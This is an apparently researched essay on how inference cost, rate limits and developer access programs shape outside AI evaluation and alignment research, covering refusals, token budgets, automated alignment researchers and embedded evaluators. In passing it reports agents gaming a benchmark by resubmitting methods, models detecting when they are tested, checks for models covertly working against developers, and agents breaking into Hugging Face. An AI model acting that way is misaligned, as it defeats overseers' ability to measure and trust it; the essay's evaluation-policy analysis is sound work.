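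If a model refuses a share *r* of attempts, a tester needs *n*/(1 − *r*) runs to get *n* usable ones. A 90% refusal rate therefore requires ten times as many runs, which a larger budget can cover, but no budget is large enough if the model refuses every attempt. Even at 90%, the answered attempts may be a misleading sample, because the model may refuse the most dangerous requests and answer the rest.

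Two months later, OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which the model must get genetic sequences past the screening systems of companies that make DNA. The version planned for release refused. The version without refusals scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, though its method would be inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out. With access only to the release version, SecureBio would have had no result on this task, however many tokens it used.

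Testers also need the version with safeguards, because they cannot measure how well the safeguards work on a version without them. SecureBio tested the safeguards after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group, and the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models.

Deeper access can also make a test cheaper. With grey-box access, a tester can see the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model picks a certain single-letter answer less than once in 1,000 times. Ruling out a higher rate takes 2,995 runs without token probabilities, but only one call with them. This works only if the model answers directly. If it reasons first or acts as an agent, the answer depends on everything it wrote along the way, so the tester again has to run it many times.

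Information from the developer can also reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. Internal test results can show an evaluator where to look, and OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine model access and information in three levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, suits a significant jump in ability. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, suits a step change or a release decision that depends on the results. Astra would call for at least AL2, based on OpenAI's description of it.

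Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets. Token probabilities, for example, can reveal a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Evaluators would still have to agree in advance on what they can use, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it may be hard to anticipate everything they will need.

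### How much a tester can spend in four days

Evaluators told Axios that they often share a single connection to an unreleased model with other testers. The connection has a rate limit, a cap on how much they can use it in a given time, and they quickly reach it. The most tokens a tester can use is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

budget ÷ price per token, or rate limit × time

Suppose a developer allows 1 million tokens a minute and five testers share the connection equally, so each gets 200,000. These numbers are invented. In four days of running day and night, each tester can use at most

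200,000 × 60 × 24 × 4 = 1.15 billion tokens

At GPT-6 Astra's September prices, an agent run that uses caching well would cost about $1.92 per million tokens. At that rate, each tester could spend at most about $2,200 in four days.

| Window | Share of the connection | Most tokens | Runs of 50 million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | One fifth | 1.15 billion | 23 | $2,200 |
| 4 days | All of it | 5.76 billion | 115 | $11,100 |
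| 28 days (20 business days) | One fifth | 8.06 billion | 161 | $15,500 |
| 28 days (20 business days) | All of it | 40.3 billion | 806 | $77,400 |

In the first row, a tester with $1 million gets 23 runs, the same number as a tester with $2,200. That is too few to try each of 100 tasks even once. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, 23 runs give a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, compared with 3 for the 806 runs in the last row.

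Cost matters more when evaluators have better access. In the last row, the tester with $2,200 can afford less than 3% of the tokens that the developer would allow. If a developer gave every evaluator the full 20 business days and a private connection, cost would then limit many of them.

The result depends heavily on whether the developer counts cached tokens toward the rate limit, as the table assumes. If only new tokens counted, the four-day limit for one fifth of the connection would be about twenty times higher in this example, and using all of it would cost about $45,000. Evaluators rarely publish their rate limits, so outsiders can't tell which case is typical.

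Some tests take too long for a short window, whatever the rate limit. Epoch's 19-day MirrorCode run would take up most of a 28-day window and would not fit into SecureBio's window of six calendar days. Running many copies at once wouldn't shorten the run.

Testers also can't spend the whole access window running the model. If setting up the tests takes a day and checking the results takes another, a four-day window leaves two days for running the model, and the limit in the first row falls to 11 runs. More staff might speed this up, but qualified people are scarce too. UK AISI lists finances, people and time as limits that force evaluators to set priorities.

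### Which failures would unlimited credits have cured?

Suppose every evaluator had been given unlimited API credits, but the windows, rate limits and versions of the models had stayed the same.

| Failure | Would credits have cured it? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| HAL ran each task only once | Yes | Tokens |
| ARC Prize did not retest six models on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Tokens |
| SecureBio reduced the scope of its Astra evaluation | Probably not | Time |
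| Testers reached the usage cap on a shared connection | No | A higher rate limit |
| GPT-5.5 refused much of SecureBio's protein-design test | No | A version without trained refusals |
| EquiStamp needed unpublished software flaws for a harder test | No | Cash |
| Outsiders could not repeat the o3 preview's 87.5% run | No | The model |

Cost is the main obstacle for models already on sale, and both of the failures that credits would have fixed involved such models. For unreleased models, the evidence points to time and access, but it is thinner, coming mostly from interviews and a few organizations' disclosures. SecureBio's tests may also be unusually cheap. Asking each of the 322 questions in its virology test ten times would cost only about $1,600 at Astra's September price, even at 10,000 output tokens per answer. A group that tests long cyberattacks before release could run out of both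 money and time.

Credits would also do little about models that detect when they are being tested, which Chan described to Axios as a growing problem. Running a test more times when the model can detect it only measures the model's behavior under testing more precisely. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts, which only the developer can provide, could help evaluators distinguish good behavior from the effects of test awareness.

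## Does inference cost concentrate alignment research inside the developers?

Alignment research is work on making AI models behave as people intend and finding out when they don't. Developers, universities, non-profits and government institutes all do it. One argument is that inference cost concentrates this research inside the developers, because models do their best work at expensive settings, and developers pay only the running cost while outsiders pay list price. On this argument, research that needs those settings ends up being done by developers.

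Larger token budgets improve results on long, hard tasks, though not on everything (on AISI's medical questions, they added almost nothing). Developers probably also pay less per token than outsiders do, but outsiders don't know how much less. If a developer's running cost were a third of its list price, which is an invented figure, its own researchers would get three times as many tokens for the same money. In AISI's example of a model that gains 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of the token budget, three times the tokens would add 8.6 points. If the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, outsiders would reach today's internal price in about six to eight months. That advantage is useful, but it wouldn't keep outside researchers out of a field.

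The size of a developer's compute budget matters more than its discount on inference. A developer already has the chips, and it can assign more of them to a safety team than a university group could rent. Researchers inside the company aren't billed for using the chips, but they still have to compete for them with paying customers and the next training run.

Whether alignment research moves inside the developers depends on how much of it needs expensive inference. Testing models, studying their internals and using them to do the research require very different amounts of inference.

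### Testing and the study of internals

For testing, "concentration" mostly means that high inference prices reduce outside work rather than moving it into the developers. When an outside group drops a test because it can't afford it, the developer doesn't take that test over, and it would have run its own tests anyway. The independent check is lost, and nobody inside the company can replace it.

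Lower token prices would not help researchers study the internals of closed models, because the weights are not available to them. Such research takes little compute on small open-weight models. In one experiment on changing a model's personality by editing its weights, an AI agent repeated its test on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each repetition took about 7 GPU-hours.

Cost is also a barrier to studying the internals of the largest open-weight models. Services that sell cheap tokens for these models normally return text, not activations, so a researcher who wants activations has to rent enough hardware to hold the whole model, even for a handful of prompts. A well-funded lab can easily afford this, but a doctoral student usually can't. As a result, much of what outsiders learn about internals comes from models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

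### Academics test old models, but is cost the reason?

Industry led universities in AI research before inference became expensive. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, and hired about 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The first reasoning models came out in late 2024, so the cost of running them can't explain a divide that was already this wide. Training compute, data and salaries are more likely explanations.

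*Frontier Lag* (2026) is the largest recent study of which models academics test. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models on practical tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other areas. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best model on the market at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

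Across the 12,668 papers with a calculable gap, the median was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. In late 2025 and early 2026, GPT-4o, from 2024, was still the most common best model in a paper.

The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about when tests took place. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

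| Assumption about the test date | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before | 10.45 |
| 365 days before | 3.83 |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 |

The last two rows are close together, which suggests that many papers test their models about a year before publication. If so, slow publishing accounts for much of the headline gap. Researchers who report the test date may also be more careful and choose better models. Either way, 3.52 is the better estimate of how far behind researchers, at least careful ones, are when they run their tests.

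Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost as a possible cause but did not test it. They had planned a partial test that would have compared each paper's model with the best reasonably priced model of the day, instead of the best at any price. If the gap had mostly disappeared, cost would have been a plausible explanation. They didn't run the test because they had no record of every model's price on every date since 2022. They had also planned to account for authors' type of institution when analyzing whether papers with negative conclusions test weaker models, but did not do so. The study therefore can't show whether authors at companies test newer models than authors at universities.

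For most of these papers, cost is not a very convincing explanation. A typical study gives a model a set of questions and scores the answers. With 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each and answers of 1,000 tokens, the test costs $44 on GPT-6.2 Astra at its November price. A reasoning model that wrote ten times as much would cost about $400, which most researchers with a grant can afford. Habit, slow ethics approvals, free accounts and not knowing that a better model exists all seem at least as likely. Long agent tasks are an exception, but they are a small part of this literature.

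The study also provides little evidence about alignment research, because it covers applied fields. The gap varied from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, so the more technical field was much closer to the best models. Alignment researchers are probably closer still, because following new releases is part of their job. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that grants without money for model access could concentrate frontier evaluation in a few well-funded labs with close ties to industry, but their data don't show this happening.

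The study itself shows how outsiders can get by with cheaper models. The researchers had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read and classify 112,303 papers, but switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7% as much per token, partly to save money. They checked its judgments against those of other models and of people, and it was good enough for sorting papers.

### What it costs to have models do alignment research

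Alignment research done by models seems to be the kind most affected by high inference costs, because it uses large amounts of inference. The best cost figures come from two Anthropic studies.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI smarter than they are. The strong model's best possible performance exceeds the weak teacher's, and the score is the share of that gap that training closes. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap. The agents spent five more days and closed 97%. Their 800 hours of agent time cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 an hour.

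The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave the agents a broader task. They had to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. They shared their results on a forum and continued for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

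The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, including on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. For seven of the ten, Chen and colleagues also collected proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

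An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the humans. At that rate, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960 per behavior, or $9,600 for all ten, excluding GPU time. If the full cost were $22 per agent-hour, as in April, the total would be about $53,000, which a small non-profit could pay.

These rates don't apply to every project, as an outside study shows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 for model use and separate GPU credits for each. One question was how to break a model's personality into traits and control them, which matters for safety, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed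 the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also repeated the tabular data question with a different model.

| Study | Agent | What the figure covers | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Tokens and model training | $22 |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Tokens | $4 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 with subagents | Tokens | $7 to $9 |
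| Kirgis and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents | Tokens | about $60 |

The last two figures follow from how much of the $3,000 each agent spent and how long it took. Opus 4.8 spent well under half of the money in both runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of it in just over two days.

An outside group's options depend on which of these rates applies. A researcher at $150 an hour costs $300,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. The same money would keep more than eight agents running continuously for a year at $4 an hour, but only about half an agent at $60. At list price, a developer running 1,000 agents all year would pay $35 million at the low rate and over $500 million at the high one. No university group can match either amount, so price keeps these groups from working at that scale, though a group that wants only a few agents can afford them.

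### Does more inference buy better research?

If research improves with the number of attempts, whoever can pay for the most attempts will make the most progress. Otherwise, a developer running a thousand agents may discover little that ten agents could not.

Anthropic suggests in its April post that the volume of experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. In the August study, scores kept rising as the agents tried more methods. But the problems in both studies had a score that agents could work to improve. Anthropic says it chose the April problem because it is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

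The results of Kirgis and colleagues suggest the opposite for open-ended questions. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours, on the basis of small, unconvincing experiments. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed much, and the unspent budgets support that view. The GPT-5.6 Sol run is less clear, because it ran out of money just after it began to test its idea on a larger scale. I still expect the basic finding to hold for the models of that summer, although there were only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts, and some of the team were publicly skeptical about AI automating its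 own development.

So for now, bulk inference gives developers an advantage in the part of alignment research that has good benchmarks, though nobody has measured how large that part is.

The difficulty of checking results is a second limit on bulk research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how automated alignment research could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Many of the tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so the work could look convincing but contain serious errors that both people and agents miss. The developer would then be confident in a model that isn't safe. Even with clear benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance.

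Outside researchers could do some of this checking without much money. Anthropic published the software from the August study, and retraining a small model with one of the winning methods takes half an hour on one GPU. Reading hundreds of agent-written methods takes much longer, and few people know the field well enough to do it.

### If the first human-level AI is expensive to run

The strongest version of the concentration argument concerns future systems. Ord set out the background in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

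Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which the developer can use to run copies of the model once training ends. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. But if the model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A new model would then have a smaller effect on the world in its first months.

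It would also cost more to use. On earlier trends, Ord would have expected the first AI systems with roughly human-level ability to cost much less than human workers. Heavy use of inference could push their cost above human wages for a while. Ord sees a possible benefit in this, because people could study such systems for safety, or demonstrate them to world leaders, before the systems transform the economy.

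Open-weight models would matter less if inference were very expensive, because publishing the weights spares users the cost of training but not the cost of inference. A model that costs hundreds of dollars an hour to run is of little use to most researchers, even if its weights are free. It is also less useful to criminals.

Ord doesn't discuss who would direct these expensive systems at safety work, so the following is an inference from his argument, with invented numbers. Suppose the first such system costs $500 an hour at list price. An outside group with $5 million a year could buy 10,000 hours, about what five full-time researchers work in a year. Suppose the developer can run 10,000 copies at once and gives 1% of them to its safety team. Running all year, those 100 copies would work 876,000 hours, as much as 438 researchers. During the period when Ord hopes people will study the system,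 nearly all the research that the system itself could contribute would happen at the developer, on questions the developer chose.

The high price would also discourage safety research inside the company. If the developer could sell those 876,000 hours to customers at $500 each, giving them to its safety team would mean forgoing $438 million in revenue. The amount of automated safety research would then depend on how much revenue the company was willing to give up.

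Falling prices would limit how long this lasts. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the hour that costs $500 would cost $50 to $100 a year later. The outside group could then afford the equivalent of 25 to 50 researchers, though probably using a system that the developer has already surpassed.

The premise may be wrong for two reasons. First, on tasks with a clear score, agents already cost far less than people, at $4 an hour against $150, so the first systems to do a given kind of research well may be cheap from the start. Ord himself points out that extra inference helps much more with some tasks than with others. Second, developers may use the extra inference during training instead. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned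 this way. Outsiders could then afford the finished model. They would still lack access to the slow, expensive version that produced its training data, but because the developer didn't sell it rather than because of its price.

### How far open-weight models can stand in

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months in 2026. That is a short wait for a researcher who wants to study how models of a certain ability behave, rather than one company's product. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run, as AISI's estimates for its simulated cyberattacks show.

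Extra inference might make up for part of the lag. Ord offers a rule of thumb in which increasing inference tenfold is worth about as much as increasing training compute fivefold (more exactly, by a factor of 10 to the power 0.7). By this rule, a model with a tenth of its rival's training compute needs about 27 times as much inference to match it. If GLM-5.2 needed that much more, an attempt that AISI priced at $46 would cost about $1,240. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, and many methods of using more inference stop helping at some point. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack with plenty of tokens left.

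A lot of alignment research doesn't need a frontier model as its subject. Both Anthropic studies used open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for their main experiments. Anthropic uses open-weight models for all projects in its fellowship program, which produced both studies. If researchers with the company's backing choose small public models, outsiders who do the same aren't obviously at a disadvantage. The agents doing the research were frontier models, but anyone could buy access to them at list price.

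Finding out whether a method also works on a frontier model is harder. In April, Anthropic used its own training system to try its agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 and saw no statistically significant improvement. The results on small models had been misleading, or at least incomplete, and only people with access to Sonnet 4's training could discover that.

Chen and colleagues got a better result in August, when they had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one, which used only about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviors. The released Opus 4.8, with the full training, reached 72%. This may be the most important result in either study, since it comes closest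 to using one generation of AI to align the next. The experiment didn't require the most expensive model to do the research, since Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, but it did require an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic doesn't sell.

### Secrecy, restrictions and pay

Outsiders can't fully judge that result either. Anthropic says the solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but its summary doesn't break down the figure, so only someone who knows what that procedure contains can check it. The paper instead compares the 2,400 examples with published training recipes. One recipe used about 300,000 pairs of answers and another used over 1.4 million human comparisons, roughly 125 to 600 times as many.

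Developers also restrict what their released models will do. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, on their research questions because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic had good reason to do this, since those abilities could speed up the development of dangerous systems. But alignment research uses many of the same skills, so such limits could keep outsiders from using the best models for safety work at any price. If developers routinely impose them, they would concentrate automated alignment research inside the developers much more effectively than high token prices would.

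Researchers also move to developers for the work they can do there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at frontier labs may have greater incentives, more resources and more time than the 28 people in their comparison group. Those incentives include pay and the chance to work on models before anyone else sees them. Researchers who join a developer for these reasons take years of experience with them. Cheaper tokens would help the colleagues they leave behind run more experiments, but would not give them access to the developer's unfinished models and training systems.

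## What do developers' access programs give outsiders, and on what terms?

Developers give outside researchers API credits, fund fellowships, let selected evaluators use unreleased models for free, and let some evaluators work inside the company. Any researcher who meets a few conditions can apply for credits, but the usual grant is only $1,000. Fellowships and access to unreleased models are worth far more, but few people get them.

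### What $1,000 in credits buys

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program grants up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months on any of the company's public models. According to a June 2026 copy of the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a non-profit that does research. OpenAI particularly wants to support people with little funding. A grantee who needs more credits must apply again.

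Anthropic also gives $1,000 in credits, and more only in rare cases. The credits are for work on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (March 2026). Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and replies only to the ones it approves.

Google's equivalent, the Gemini Academic Program, offers credits and higher rate limits to faculty, staff and PhD students, but Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* gives no amount. Google still listed the program in June 2026, according to a copy of its documentation on the website Tech Dev Notes (2026).

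A $1,000 grant pays for little agent testing. It covers seven runs of GAIA at the median cost, or about a third of the most expensive run. On PaperBench, it covers two of the 20 papers, so evaluating one agent on the full benchmark would take ten grants.

The grant pays for much more testing when the questions are short. A test with 1,000 short questions costs $44 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a grantee could run it more than 20 times with different wordings and see how much the answers change. That fits one of the research areas on OpenAI's application page, how well models cope with typos and rephrased questions. At $10 a run, AISI's average for cyber tasks, the grant covers 100 agent runs. If the agent doesn't misbehave in any of them, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 3%. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, five Claude agents needed $960 of inference to work on one kind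 of bad behavior. A grant would just cover that, but not the GPU time.

OpenAI also invites proposals on how its models work internally, but the credits are little help with that because they don't include white-box access.

The grants also arrive slowly. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and issues credits four to six weeks after it finishes a review. Someone who applied when GPT-6 Astra came out in early September would probably have received credits in November, and by November 21 OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reviews applications every month, which suits work on new models better.

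Anthropic has offered much larger grants to other scientists. Its AI for Science program gives up to $20,000 in credits, according to the University of British Columbia's notice *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). Anthropic says the program focuses on biology and the life sciences. The $20,000 figure is from May 2025 and may have changed. It is 20 times the standard grant for safety research and would cover two PaperBench evaluations. R&D World reported that in July 2026 OpenAI announced free ChatGPT for up to 100,000 academics, separately from its API credits. A chat subscription can help researchers write code and papers, but they would still need the API to run thousands of automated tests.

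### Fellowships, and knowing someone at the company

When Anthropic launched its fellowship program in 2024, it offered 10 to 15 people funding and a mentor for six months of full-time safety research. The fellows' topics included testing for dangerous capabilities and making models harder to manipulate. One fellowship project, the April 2026 study of AI agents doing alignment research, cost as much as 18 standard credit grants.

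Fellows also get to know the company's staff, and these contacts can be more useful than the money. Ordinary grantees must follow Anthropic's usage policy even when they study jailbreaks, and the company may act against the account of anyone who breaks it too often. Researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to request an exemption. Others can apply to the company's bug bounty program, which rewards people who find ways around its safeguards.

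Anthropic has a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, since such an exemption would be easy to abuse. But as a result, the people with the most freedom to attack the company's models are often those with the closest ties to its staff.

### Free use before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of hacking, scheming, planning of laboratory work and the ability to work alone on long tasks. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research and the security firms Vaultis and Dreadnode among the partners that test its models, including Gemini 3. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a "very limited number" of testing partners, and ordinary credits don't give access to them.

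These testers often don't pay for what they use, as with the tokens that METR receives from developers.

Free use comes with conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to o3-mini and other forthcoming models. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited them to safety research and barred them from sharing their access. OpenAI could read their prompts and the models' answers to enforce the terms, and could end their access.

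A developer that can read an evaluator's prompts can see the secret test questions, so the evaluator has to trust it not to train on them. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a way around this, which it calls double-blind evaluation. The model and the test both run in a sealed part of Google's cloud, where the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the questions. This wouldn't help a researcher who needs to see the model's internals.

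### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that many risks depend on how a company handles a model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Evaluators need such access to check this, because prompting the finished product can't reveal it.

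Anthropic started with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, whose staff test Anthropic's safeguards and whether its models act in line with human values. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. The researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

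OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organizations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information from reports |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may question |
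| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers only |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's pilot has the most detailed public terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they can send prompts to intermediate versions of models and study training records, including the rewards and any available reasoning. OpenAI also provides the computing power for their tests, according to its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*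 (2026). Inference cost should therefore no longer be a serious obstacle for these six people.

Critics say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

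The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge, since an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would struggle to do the job. Still, the pilots are much better than a few days of sending prompts to a nearly finished model. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the choice of assessors but insists that OpenAI has not kept the pledge.

Outsiders who work inside the company can still run short of time. When two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones. Using more inference let them cover more of the records, but not as well as if they had spent weeks reading them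 carefully.

### How free compute affects independence

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. But according to NPR, METR has said that it works with nonpublic models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power, and that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Access to unreleased models is probably the stronger of these incentives. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). METR could buy a lot of tokens with that money, but it can't buy access to unreleased models. A smaller group that depends on free tokens for all its work would be in a weaker position.

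METR also has personal ties to AI companies. It shares a research center with some of their employees, and some people on the project covered by its disclosure have close relationships with company staff. METR says it now has a policy of weighing possible bias against the skills it needs. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies. Disclosure is therefore more realistic than a ban on all such ties.

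Accenture's conflict of interest is more direct. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and another part of Anthropic partners with Accenture to get businesses to use Claude. A harsh report could put both relationships at risk. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which don't mention it. This doesn't show that Accenture softens its findings, but readers can't rule it out.

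Payment also makes it harder to tell an evaluator from a contractor. Goodfire will study models' internals at OpenAI, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Contract work on safety can be valuable, but it doesn't give the public an independent check.

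Independence also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this characterization and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

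Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the two accounts may overlap, because telling an evaluator about internal work could break a confidentiality policy. A contract that clearly specifies what employees may tell evaluators would help. Apollo's agreement is clear but strict. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This protects employees who follow the procedure but may deter someone who wants to report a problem quietly.

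### Terms that matter more than the amount

**Publication.** Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish their results, according to UA.News. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only evaluator at the highest level, can also publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

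OpenAI's terms for Apollo give OpenAI more control. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can publicly explain how these limits affect its conclusions. That right is important because readers could otherwise mistake a report with missing evidence for one that found no problems.

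**Strongest settings.** Researchers can use credits to run a model at its highest reasoning effort, but the credits run out quickly. At GPT-6 Astra's September price, $1,000 pays for about 156 maximum-length replies. Evaluators with free use avoid this problem if the developer lets them use the same settings that customers will have.

Credits cover only public models, with their safeguards on. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts credit holders from its usage policy, so researchers who test those safeguards may have their accounts suspended. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake, but the appeal may not be resolved in time for a conference deadline.

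Low rate limits and short notice can keep a tester from using all the compute a developer offers. OpenAI lets grantees apply for higher limits, and Google includes higher limits in its academic program.

**Stable access.** Researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model the developer has withdrawn. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to the same version also protects independence, because it makes it harder for developers to pick out their best results. Anthropic gives access to some retired models on request, but at the standard price and outside the credit program.

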